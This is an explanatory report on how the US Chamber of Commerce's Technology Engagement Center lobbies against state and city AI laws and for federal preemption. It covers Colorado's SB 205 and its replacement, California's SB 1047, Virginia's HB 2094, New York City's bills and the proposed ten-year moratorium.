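# The US Chamber of Commerce's Technology Engagement Center and its campaign against state AI laws

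## What is C_TEC, and what does it want from AI law?

The Chamber Technology Engagement Center, or C_TEC, is the technology-policy arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby. It develops the Chamber's positions on artificial intelligence, data privacy, telecommunications, drones and self-driving cars, and argues for them before Congress, federal agencies, governors and state legislatures. Since 2024, much of its AI work has aimed to stop states from writing broad AI laws and to get one federal standard instead. It opposed Colorado's SB 205, a 2024 law on the use of AI in important decisions about people, which the state repealed in May 2026 before it took effect. It also opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on safety duties for developers of the most powerful AI models, which the governor vetoed.

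### The Chamber and the people who speak for it

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a private membership association founded in 1912, not a government body. It describes itself on its website as the world's largest business organization, with members ranging from small businesses and start-ups to trade associations and global corporations. Local chambers of commerce also belong to it but are independent, as are state chambers such as CalChamber in California. Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry group that also works on AI bills, is a separate organization.

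The U.S. Chamber of Commerce can still get local chambers to support a federal bill. More than 100 state and local chambers and business associations signed its *Secure Data Act State and Local Chamber Letter* (2026), which asked a House committee to advance a national privacy law.

C_TEC's mission is to promote the role of technology in the economy and to advocate for "rational policy solutions," according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Technology Engagement Center* page. Member companies take part through working groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) set up the AI group in July 2019, with co-chairs from Accenture and Splunk and vice-chairs from Clarifai and IBM. By December 2024 the group had more than 160 companies from over 30 industries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) named Ravi Kumar S. as the group's chair. He is chief executive of the IT services company Cognizant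 and a member of the Chamber's board. The privacy group is larger, with nearly 300 companies and trade associations, and writes model legislation, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's staff profile *Jordan Crenshaw*.

Crenshaw, a lawyer who once worked for the leadership of the Virginia Senate, is C_TEC's senior vice president and its main voice on AI. Michael Richards ran its policy work as executive director until 2026 and wrote much of its public case against state AI laws. Jeff Tomkowitz handles testimony on state and local bills. Neil Bradley, one of the Chamber's most senior officers, and Marty Durbin, its senior vice president for policy (Ledbetter, 2025), speak on AI for the Chamber as a whole.

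### Members, money and what stays private

Bloomberg Government's *US Chamber Reveals $100 Million to Boost Policy, Courts Agenda* (2026) describes the Chamber as the country's biggest-spending lobbying group. It has 95 in-house lobbyists, the largest team of any organization in the 2025 ranking by Legis1, a service that compiles federal disclosure filings. Annual spending among the top 50 organizations in that ranking ranged from $10.8 million to $71.2 million. The Chamber reported spending $13.65 million on in-house lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1.

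These totals cover everything the Chamber lobbies on, from taxes to trade. Federal filings list the issues but do not split the money among them, so outsiders cannot tell how much goes to AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Annual Report* likewise does not separate AI from other issues in its activity counts. It reports 434 meetings between Chamber staff and members of Congress that year, and 976 op-eds, letters, emails and meetings aimed at chosen policymakers by 198 outside organizations and individuals the Chamber recruited.

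The Chamber also does not publish a full list of its members or donors. During an earlier midterm campaign, The Nation's *Guess Who's About to Buy Congress* inferred the sources of its money from its board, partial membership lists and the tax forms of large corporations. The available evidence suggests that the Chamber relies heavily on a few large donors. Common Dreams (2014) carried an analysis by the watchdog group Public Citizen, which found that 64 donors had supplied more than half of the Chamber's contributions. At the Institute for Legal Reform, the Chamber's affiliate on lawsuits, 21 donors had supplied $27.3 million of $43.6 million. These figures are more than a decade old and may not describe the Chamber's finances now.

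In June 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) announced the largest donation in its history, $100 million from a long-standing member who is also anonymous. The money will support a campaign named the New Fight for Free Enterprise, which includes work with more than 1,500 state and local partners to counter "anti-business policies early," before they spread from one government to the next. The donor does not allow it to be spent on election activity or general operating costs. The announcement does not mention AI, and there is no public evidence that the donor had AI in mind. Neither C_TEC's budget nor the amount each company contributes to its AI work is public.

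### One hiring tool, three states

The campaign centers on preemption, in which federal law displaces state or local law on the same subject. Suppose a firm in Ohio sells software that ranks job applicants, and employers in three other states buy it. State A requires the employer to tell applicants that AI is screening them. State B requires an outside auditor to check the tool for bias every year. State C has no AI law. The Chamber calls this a "patchwork," meaning that a business that operates nationally must follow different rules at once.

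Congress could leave things as they are, or it could intervene in one of three ways. It could pass a federal notice rule that replaces all state AI rules on hiring, which is full preemption. It could pass the same rule as a minimum and let states go further, which is floor preemption. Or it could impose a moratorium that bars states from passing or enforcing AI-specific rules for a set number of years, whether or not a federal rule exists.

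| What Congress does | Duties in State A | Duties in State B | Duties in State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | State notice rule | State audit rule | No AI-specific duty |
| Full preemption | Federal notice rule | Federal notice rule; the audit duty ends | Federal notice rule |
| Floor preemption | Notice | Federal notice rule and state audit rule | Federal notice rule |
| Moratorium without a federal rule | None while it lasts | None while it lasts | None while it lasts |

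The choice could harm the applicant in State B the most and benefit the Ohio firm the most. Ordinary discrimination law would normally apply throughout, because a statute aimed at AI-specific rules leaves general law alone unless Congress writes it more broadly. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation into a tax bill (Fortune, 2025). Richards (2025) defended it as a way to give Congress time to write a federal framework.

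### The principles

Three documents describe what the Chamber wants instead of state laws. The first is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation Report and Recommendations* (2023). Two former members of Congress, the Democrat John Delaney and the Republican Mike Ferguson, chaired the Commission. Its other members came from universities, companies such as IBM, Salesforce and Bank of America, and think tanks including the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute. The Commission heard more than 87 witnesses over a year. A notice on the cover attributes the report's views to the Commission alone, so it is not quite a statement of Chamber policy. But C_TEC told a Senate subcommittee that it had commissioned the work, in a letter that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) published that May, and the Chamber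 still cites the report. The other two documents state the Chamber's own positions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities* (2026) is a two-page list of requests to policymakers, and *Marty Durbin Written Testimony* (Durbin, 2026) is Durbin's testimony to a House subcommittee on June 30, 2026.

All three start from existing law. The law already forbids employers from using software to reject applicants because of their race, and the Commission held that AI "cannot hide or shield human behavior." It wanted agencies to have more money and technical staff to enforce existing rules. It also concluded that regulation would have to mandate some disclosure so that officials could tell whether a given use of AI broke the law. Durbin likewise asked lawmakers to use current consumer protection, privacy and discrimination statutes, including state ones, before proposing new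 ones. The Chamber therefore objects to state laws written specifically for AI, not to every state law that affects it.

The Chamber wants new laws only for harms that current law misses. Its model is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025 and which, in Durbin's summary, makes it a crime to distribute intimate deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) of people without their consent. The statute suits the Chamber's argument because it deals with one identifiable harm and punishes the person who spreads the image, without setting general duties for everyone who builds or uses AI. The Commission had identified the same gap in 2023, but it observed that almost every state already had a law against sharing intimate images without consent and suggested that legislators amend those laws to include deepfakes.

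C_TEC also wants a rule's strictness to depend on risk and use. Durbin contrasted software for routine business analytics with tools that affect health care, housing and employment, where tighter safeguards may be appropriate. The Commission's earlier recommendations were more detailed. It wanted the law to require impact assessments, in which a company examines the harm a system could do, for uses of AI that affect legal rights, safety, freedom, housing, education, employment or health care. The assessment would determine whether a particular use was high-risk; a use would not count as high-risk merely because it fell in one of those fields. Before a high-risk system was released, its developer and the business deploying it, not the individual user, would have to meet legal safeguards and disclosure duties. For lower-risk uses, the Commission preferred voluntary standards, such as the risk-management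 framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

Under that scheme, the Ohio firm's hiring tool would need an impact assessment but not the outside audit State B requires. The Commission declined to recommend mandatory third-party audits because there were no agreed technical standards for them in early 2023, and because a company could shop around for a lenient auditor.

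The remaining principle, one national standard, is the newest of the four in its current form. The Commission built its report on five "pillars": apply existing law, fill gaps, regulate by risk, coordinate among federal agencies, and encourage private-sector approaches. None of them deals with the division of power between Washington and the states, and the Commission addressed its call for consistency to federal agencies with overlapping jurisdictions. By the end of 2023, however, the Chamber was citing the report in support of a federal framework. It did so in *Regulating AI* (2023), which a local chamber reposted and whose full title includes the claim that a patchwork is not the answer. By 2026, national consistency was first in Durbin's list of principles. In the priorities document, the Chamber more bluntly asks Congress for legislation that "prevents states from doing Congress's job,"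 and it puts the loss from state AI laws at more than $50 billion in GDP and a quarter of a million jobs.

The tone has also changed. One of the Commission's main findings was that "a failure to regulate AI will harm the economy"; the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) reworded this in its press release as a failure to "smartly regulate" AI. The Commission criticized the European Union's draft AI Act for treating whole fields as high-risk, but it listed alignment with Europe as a benefit of risk-based regulation. Durbin told Congress not to import the European model at all.

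### The older campaign for one privacy law

The Chamber sought a single national rule on privacy before it sought one on AI. Crenshaw (2026), in *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, dates its calls for a national privacy law back more than a decade. According to an earlier edition of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Technology Engagement Center* page, the Chamber backed a national privacy bill from Representative Suzan DelBene, a Democrat, while Crenshaw testified in North Dakota on a state privacy bill. The current bill for a national privacy law is H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act, which was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June 2026.

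The bill would let people find out how companies use their data, get a copy of it, have it deleted, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data, such as biometric information or precise location. The bill would also apply directly to AI by letting people opt out of automated profiling in decisions on lending, employment and housing. An applicant might have a federal right to refuse screening by the Ohio firm's software.

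Most of this comes from state law. Virginia's privacy statute is the template for what the Chamber calls the Consensus Privacy Approach. By Crenshaw's count, 20 states have enacted it, under nine Democratic and eleven Republican governors. Four weeks later, Durbin put the number at more than 23. In its priorities document, the Chamber lists Colorado among the states to copy on privacy, but says that Colorado's and California's AI laws threaten the economy.

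In his statement, Crenshaw argued that earlier federal proposals would have preempted only state rules "covered by" the national law. The Supreme Court read similar language narrowly in *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), a railroad safety case, holding that federal rules "cover" a subject only if they substantially subsume it. Under that test, a federal law that required notice to job applicants but did not mention audits might leave State B's audit rule in force. Congress would have to match every duty that any state had created, and a state could avoid preemption by creating a new one. The SECURE Data Act instead preempts state laws "related to" its subject, a phrase that Crenshaw expects courts to read as calling for a single set of rules.

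The Chamber wants the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to enforce the law, and it opposes a private right of action, which would let individuals sue. Crenshaw's main example of the problem with private suits was the more than 4,000 cases that lawyers have brought against companies over ordinary website tools such as cookies, using wiretapping statutes written for telephone eavesdropping. He argued that such cases enrich lawyers, do little for consumers, and lead courts to interpret the same law differently.

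Opponents of the SECURE Data Act want a federal floor that states can build on, which the Chamber rejects. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law, asked Congress in April 2026 to set "a floor, not a ceiling," TechInformed reported, and warned that the bill would strip away state protections. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, noted that twelve states require companies to honor a browser or device setting that opts a person out of data sales and targeted advertising everywhere at once, while the bill has no such requirement.

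## Which state and local AI bills has it opposed, and what happened to them?

Between May 2024 and May 2026, the Chamber asked governors to veto at least four bills on AI and algorithms. Governors vetoed three of them, in California, Virginia and Colorado. The fourth, Colorado's SB 205, became law, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect. In October 2026, the Chamber objected to much of a package of AI bills in New York City. The city council does not appear to have voted on the package yet.

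### Colorado's SB 205 and its replacement

SB 205 covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. Developers of these systems and the businesses that used them ("deployers") had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment of protected groups resulting from an automated system. According to Chambers and Partners' *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law*, an organization could generally meet that duty by, for example, supplying the documents needed for an impact assessment and disclosing foreseeable risks of discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management program and repeat the impact assessment every year.

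The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Colorado Governor Jared Polis to veto the state's AI bill on May 7, 2024. It argued that nobody had analyzed where existing law fell short before legislators drafted the bill, and that the legislature had rushed it through. It also warned that small firms, worried about lawsuits and compliance costs, might give up AI tools that help them compete with larger ones. It instead wanted a "detailed and rigorous review" of how AI regulation would affect Colorado, followed by risk-based rules to fill specific gaps.

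The complaint about speed had some basis, since the legislature passed SB 205 within a month of its introduction. In the rest of the letter, the Chamber did not identify any duty in the bill that it considered excessive, and it cited its own Commission's 2023 report as the better model. Yet the impact assessments the Commission had recommended are close to one of SB 205's central duties. One difference is that SB 205 treated a system as high-risk if it played a substantial part in any of the listed decisions, without waiting for an assessment.

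Polis reluctantly signed the bill on May 17. In his signing statement, he worried about the law's effect on the industry and objected that it regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent." Richards (2024), writing for C_TEC, quoted the statement at length, said it sounded more like a veto, and urged legislators in other states to heed it.

In August 2025, legislators failed to negotiate a compromise with business, consumer and labor groups and postponed the law's start date to June 30, 2026. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, which is separate from the US Chamber, welcomed the extra time in its *Colorado Chamber Statement on AI Legislation* (2025) and blamed the failure on changes that "certain groups" had sought. In spring 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, and the Justice Department supported the suit. Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein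 in AI*, describes Colorado as the first target of a federal task force that President Trump created to sue states over their AI laws. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement, and the court made that pause binding for SB 205 and any law that replaced it that session.

Polis had meanwhile formed a working group to revise the law. Its proposal became SB 26-189, which legislators introduced on May 1, 2026, and Polis signed on May 14. The bill moved even faster than SB 205, although Reed Smith's *SB 26-189* notes that supporters pointed to the group's six months of work beforehand.

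| | SB 205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty; ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Risk-management program | Required | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Required every year | Dropped |
| Notices to the attorney general about risks | Required | Dropped |
| Notice to the person before use | Required | Required |
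| After an unfavorable decision | Reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

An employer that used the Ohio firm's hiring software would no longer have to examine it for bias every year, but would still have to tell applicants about the software and explain any rejection it had influenced. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the new law also divides liability for discrimination between developer and deployer according to fault, and generally protects a developer whose customer uses a system in ways the developer did not intend. The change also had support from outside business, with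 representatives of the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition testifying for the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly.

The Chamber does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 26-189 before it passed. Two months later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) told Weiser, whose office writes the detailed rules, that the new law could reach further than any similar law in the world. It asked him to exempt general-purpose tools for summarizing or drafting when a person makes the final decision, along with fraud detection and credit checks that federal law already covers. It also proposed treating businesses as compliant if they already follow California's privacy rules or the European Union's rule on automated decisions. Two weeks earlier, Durbin had opposed importing the European model, which would go further than accepting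 compliance with the European rule.

The request with the largest effect on individuals concerned the phrase "materially influence." The law applies when a system's output is more than a minimal factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. The Chamber wanted the rules to exclude decisions in which a person reviews the output and exercises independent judgment, even if that person usually agrees with the software. It argued that the test should be whether the reviewer has the practical ability and authority to override the output, which a business could demonstrate with documented procedures and training. Under that reading, a recruiter who followed the Ohio firm's ranking almost every time might fall outside the law, and the rejected applicant would lose both the explanation and the right to human review. The Chamber has a point that a recruiter's agreement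 with a ranking does not prove that the ranking caused the decision. But a business can easily grant override authority on paper, and doing so is little evidence of how often reviewers use it.

After Weiser's office published draft rules in August, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, asked for a grace period because the rules and the law would take effect on the same day. He also wanted the office to choose the stricter of its two draft tests for influence, under which the output must be a "substantial factor" in the decision. He opposed two draft rules about the review of rejections. One said the reviewer must not be a subordinate of whoever made the rejection, which he said small firms could not manage, and the other barred AI from assisting in the review. Crenshaw argued that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. According to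 Davis Wright Tremaine, the statute also requires the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence, have enough information to understand the output, and not simply defer to it. That list does not include the independence requirement or the ban on AI assistance, so Crenshaw's objection is stronger on those two points.

The narrower law, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. But the Federal Trade Commission has suggested in a proposed policy statement that federal law may preempt it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

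### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes rather than everyday decisions about people. Its final version covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a size that few if any models had reached in 2024. The bill would have required these developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor each year and report safety incidents to the state. They would also have had to take reasonable care to keep the model from causing or enabling "critical harms," such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage.

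The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 22, 2024, while the bill was still before the legislature, and asked him to veto it if it passed unchanged. In the letter, signed by C_TEC executive vice president Tom Quaadman, the Chamber called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts and harm open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). The Chamber accepted a role for government in reducing AI's risks but offered no substitute for the bill's safety duties.

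The Chamber was especially worried about start-ups that build products on open-source models. Most of them would have had no duties under the bill, because a company that modified someone else's model became responsible for it only if it spent more than $10 million on the additional training. But the bill might have harmed them indirectly, by causing them to lose access to the best free models. The original developer did not have to be able to shut down copies outside its control, but it did have to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause critical harm. A company such as Meta might have stopped releasing its largest models rather than accept that risk.

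The Chamber did not specify which federal efforts it thought the bill would duplicate. The most relevant at the time was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of models above the same computing threshold to report their safety tests to the federal government. The order partly overlapped with the bill, but it did not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, five months after the letter, and Congress did not replace its requirements. Gioino writes that Congress had spent nearly a decade on AI hearings "while passing almost nothing to make it safer."

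Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, responded to the charge that the bill was premature by arguing that the largest AI companies had already promised to test their models for catastrophic risks, and that the bill would hold them to that promise. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, for reasons that only partly match the Chamber's. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people would use them, which resembles the Chamber's general preference for risk-based rules. But he rejected the idea that California should wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing.

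A year later he signed a successor, SB 53. It requires large developers to write and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk, publish reports about their models and report regularly to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The US Chamber does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. A California State Assembly bill analysis listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and CalChamber as opposed unless the bill was amended. The AI developer Anthropic supported it.

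### Virginia's HB 2094

Virginia's bill resembled SB 205. AGORA's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* summarizes the Virginia bill's main duties as risk management, impact assessments and disclosure of possible algorithmic discrimination.

In January 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) called the goal of the sponsor of Virginia's HB 2094 "laudable," but asked a legislative subcommittee not to pass the bill as drafted until it had studied possible conflicts with existing Virginia law. On February 19, after the bill had passed, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto it. The Chamber argued that the bill did not fit with the Virginia Human Rights Act, the state's discrimination law, but did not identify any conflicting provision of the act. Its objection about small firms was more concrete, because HB 2094 lacked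 the explicit small-business exemption in Virginia's privacy law, which the Chamber promotes as a national template.

Consumer advocates, by contrast, thought the bill was too weak. In a letter to state senators, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and other groups said it would leave Virginians without meaningful protection and opposed it unless the senators strengthened it. Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24, 2025. He called its framework "burdensome" and said it would hold back innovation, according to Steptoe's *Virginia High-Risk AI Bill Vetoed*.

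### Algorithmic prices and wages in Colorado

In 2026 Colorado's legislature passed HB26-1210, which would have stopped companies from using algorithms and personal data to set a different price for each customer or a different wage for each worker. The ban covered "surveillance data," which the bill defined as information from "observation, inference, or surveillance" that relates to a person's characteristics, online behavior or biometrics, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing, wages* (2026).

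Richards (2026) asked Polis on May 11 to veto the bill, three days before Polis signed SB 26-189. He argued that the definition was too vague for businesses to know what they could do, and that the ban might end loyalty rewards and discounts for price-sensitive customers. He also opposed the bill's private right of action, saying it would encourage abusive lawsuits over technicalities, and asked for a narrower bill aimed at predatory conduct.

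Polis vetoed the bill on June 2. Like Richards, he called it overly broad and said it could discourage discounts, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026). EPIC, which had testified for the bill, disputed this in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026), saying the bill exempted a long list of discounts that benefit consumers. Richards did not mention those exemptions in his letter. They weaken the claim about discounts, but the definition of surveillance data may still have been too unclear for businesses to follow.

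### New York City

The campaign reached city government in fall 2026. On September 25, Council Speaker Julie Menin announced a package of AI bills, and on October 5 all 51 council members held a hearing on it. Menin told Gioino that the city regulates barber shops and nail salons but hardly regulates AI. The most far-reaching bill, Introduction 2602, would ban selling or deploying an AI model in the city without outside validation and a "kill switch." Each violation would carry a $25,000 fine, according to AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the bill. Introduction 2600 would let people harmed by someone else's misuse of an AI product sue the company if poor safeguards allowed the misuse. Introduction 2605 would give whistleblowers a share of the fines.

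Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, gave the Chamber's most detailed response to any of these measures before enactment. He argued that 2602 would in effect require approval before release and would cover low-risk software as well as the most powerful models. He suggested limiting it to clearly defined high-risk uses and replacing approval with "a risk-based assessment and documentation framework." Colorado's SB 205 had required something similar. He opposed the private lawsuits and the whistleblower payments. He supported emergency planning, legal protection for workers who report safety concerns in good faith, and openness about AI incidents, provided that companies had enough time to check the facts before reporting them.

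Tomkowitz also asked whether the city needed these bills at all, given that New York State had recently enacted the RAISE Act. That law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires safety reports for the most powerful models (New York Law Journal, 2025). His argument applies to only part of the package, because the state law does not cover the customer-service chatbots, AI advertisements and ordinary business tools that the city's bills would. Tomkowitz himself complained that the bills went well beyond the most powerful models. The RAISE Act is also the kind of AI-specific state law that the Chamber wants Congress to displace. If Congress did so without passing an equivalent, the city would no longer have this reason to hold back.

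Representatives of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta testified under oath at the hearing. EPIC (2026), which also testified, reports that none of them could estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe or confirm that their company had insurance against one.

### Common objections and the question of influence

The Chamber's most frequent complaint about the text of a bill is that its definitions are too broad. It made this objection to SB 26-189, HB26-1210 and the New York package, all of which contained wording that might cover ordinary software. It also opposes private lawsuits wherever a bill would allow them, but leaving them out is not enough to win its support. It sought vetoes of SB 205 and HB 2094 even though both left enforcement to the attorney general. Approval before release came up only in New York, because none of the state bills would have required it. The Chamber's alternatives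 became more specific once a law was certain to apply. It asked Polis for further study in 2024, but by 2026 it was proposing replacement wording for individual Colorado rules.

The Chamber got the veto it wanted in three of four cases, but that does not show that its letters caused the vetoes. Others also opposed the bills in California and Virginia. By early August 2024, two weeks before the Chamber's letter on California's SB 1047, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and researchers from nine universities and campuses had opposed the bill, CalChamber (2024) reported. The Chamber's letter cited Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna. In September, a coalition led by CalChamber (2024) sent Newsom a separate veto request. In Virginia, the free-market R Street Institute's *Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin in Opposition to VA HB 2094* (2025)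 followed the Chamber's letter by a day. The head of Chamber of Progress also warned that the bill would drive AI companies away, according to the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk*.

SB 205 is the clearest case of an outcome with several causes. The Chamber asked Governor Polis to veto the bill, but he signed it. Two years later the law was replaced, after Polis, who had always doubted it, convened a working group, xAI and the Justice Department went to court, and civil-rights advocates accepted a new version. The Chamber may have added to the pressure, and it also used the doubts in Polis's signing statement to argue against bills elsewhere.

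HB26-1210 is the closest match between a letter and a governor's decision, because Polis gave two of the reasons that Richards had given. But Polis had been wary of AI regulation since 2024, and may have reached the same view independently or heard the same points from others. Records of meetings, or a veto message that drew on the Chamber's wording, would be better evidence of its influence, but none appears to be public. Colorado's final rules for SB 26-189 may provide a more direct test, since anyone will be able to compare them line by line with the draft and the changes Crenshaw requested.

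## What has it asked Congress and the White House to do?

Since 2025, the Chamber has asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI on their own, first through a ten-year moratorium and then through a single national standard. It has also praised President Trump's efforts toward the same goal. Congress has passed neither measure, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. The Chamber does not appear to have taken a public position on the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on the subject in late 2026.

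### Comments to federal agencies

The Chamber's first responses to federal AI policy did not mention state laws. In the Chamber's *AI EO Timeline* (2023), Quaadman called President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI a step toward a risk-based framework. He welcomed its plans to attract skilled workers and speed up technical standards, but thought its short deadlines would leave too little time for consultation. He also warned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau not to treat the order as "a license to do as they please." He cited the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance.

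In early 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on AI models with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or modify the model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the agency to focus on "marginal risk," meaning the danger an open model creates beyond what people could already do without it. The Chamber also objected to measuring risk by the amount of computing used in training, and preferred tests of what a model can do.

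A year later, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was preparing an AI Action Plan, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) recommended the approach of its 2023 Commission, which was to fill gaps in existing law according to risk. It also mentioned an earlier request for a new assistant secretary of commerce to coordinate AI policy outside national security.

The administration published the plan in July 2025. Richards (2025) wrote that the plan reflected many of the Chamber's principles, and listed four of its actions. Three concerned federal regulation: asking the public which rules held AI back, revising or repealing those rules, and reviewing the FTC's past investigations and orders on AI. The fourth was to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on federal funding, which would pressure states without preempting their laws. The overlap is weak evidence of the Chamber's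 influence, because Trump had already ordered the removal of barriers to AI in January, and the Chamber quoted that order approvingly in its March letter.

The Chamber made its most detailed requests in October 2025, when the same White House office asked which federal rules needed reform. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts instead with state laws. The Chamber asked for a federal strategy to preempt them and create a single national standard, but accepted a role for states in fields such as insurance.

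It also asked for a change to discrimination law. Under the federal rule on disparate impact, a job applicant can challenge a practice that screens out a protected group at a much higher rate, even if the employer meant no harm, and the employer then has to justify the practice. The Chamber wanted claims involving AI to require proof of intent and proof that the model had used information about the protected group. It argued that statistical gaps can have innocent causes, and that liability for them would discourage useful models. Suppose the Ohio firm's hiring software rejected far more women than men because it marked down applicants with gaps in their employment. Under the Chamber's proposal, a rejected woman would probably have no claim, because nobody intended the result and the software did not use her sex.

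Most of the letter concerned other federal rules that the Chamber wanted to loosen. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, for example, and complex models cannot always supply them. The Chamber proposed a "safe harbor" for lenders that use such models under internal controls. It also wanted clearer permission for banks to train models on customer data, and faster approval of AI products for the Defense Department, a process it said took 8 to 12 months. In its NTIA comment, the Chamber had supported the voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but it now asked the government to revise the framework, partly because state legislators were increasingly using it as a baseline for their own laws.

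### The ten-year moratorium

By then, the Chamber had lost its biggest fight over preemption. The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI for ten years, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. It would have applied to both existing and new laws. The House text exempted general laws that imposed the same requirements on AI and comparable non-AI technology, but it did not replace the state rules with federal ones.

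Under the Senate version, a state would have had to accept the moratorium on enforcing its AI laws only if it wanted certain federal broadband funds. The advocacy group Public Citizen called this "an impossible choice" between protecting residents and providing broadband access.

In his June 6 defense of the moratorium, Richards argued that Congress could use the time well, citing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the Senate's bipartisan "road map" on AI and the work of a House task force. Three days later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent the Senate's leaders a letter from six national associations and about 180 state and local business groups, mostly chambers of commerce. Besides the Chamber, the national associations represented career colleges, independent oil companies, meat companies, wholesalers and makers of food equipment. No national technology association signed, which fits the letter's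 claim that state AI laws also burden ordinary businesses. More than 30 California groups signed, but CalChamber and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce did not.

The coalition argued that small businesses lack the resources to follow many different rules. It also argued that one state's law can affect people in another. A company that sells one product nationally may design it for the strictest state, so residents of a state with no AI law could lose features or whole products. In the hiring example, State C's residents would be affected by State B's audit rule without having voted for the legislators who wrote it.

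This is a good argument for a national rule, but a weaker one for a moratorium without a rule. The coalition said the pause would let Congress "consider and, as necessary, adopt" specific regulations, so Congress could have adopted none. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this objection in an op-ed quoted on the Senate Commerce Committee page. He thought AI was changing too fast for a ten-year ban, and that a ban without a federal plan would give the country "the worst of both worlds," with states unable to act and no national policy in place.

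### Would existing law have been enough?

Opponents said the moratorium would leave people unprotected. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents state lawmakers, called it an overreach that endangered children's privacy and safety. Data & Society, a research institute, said it would block state efforts to prevent algorithmic discrimination in government programs and to regulate landlords' use of algorithms to set rents. The conservative Institute for Family Studies warned that it would eliminate laws against pornographic deepfakes in both Republican and Democratic states. The Teamsters union and the National Fair Housing Alliance also opposed it.

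Richards had addressed this concern in his article, writing that the FTC could still act against unfair and deceptive practices, and that state attorneys general could still enforce consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws against businesses that used AI. He cited regulators who had said that existing laws apply to AI, including Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden.

He was right that general laws would still have applied, at least under the House text. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also covered part of the Institute for Family Studies' concern. But general laws usually help people only after they learn of a harm and can prove it. Without State A's notice rule, a rejected applicant might never learn that software had ranked her, and without State B's audit, she might have no evidence that it treated women worse than men. For a similar reason, the Chamber's own Commission had accepted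 the need for some mandatory disclosure.

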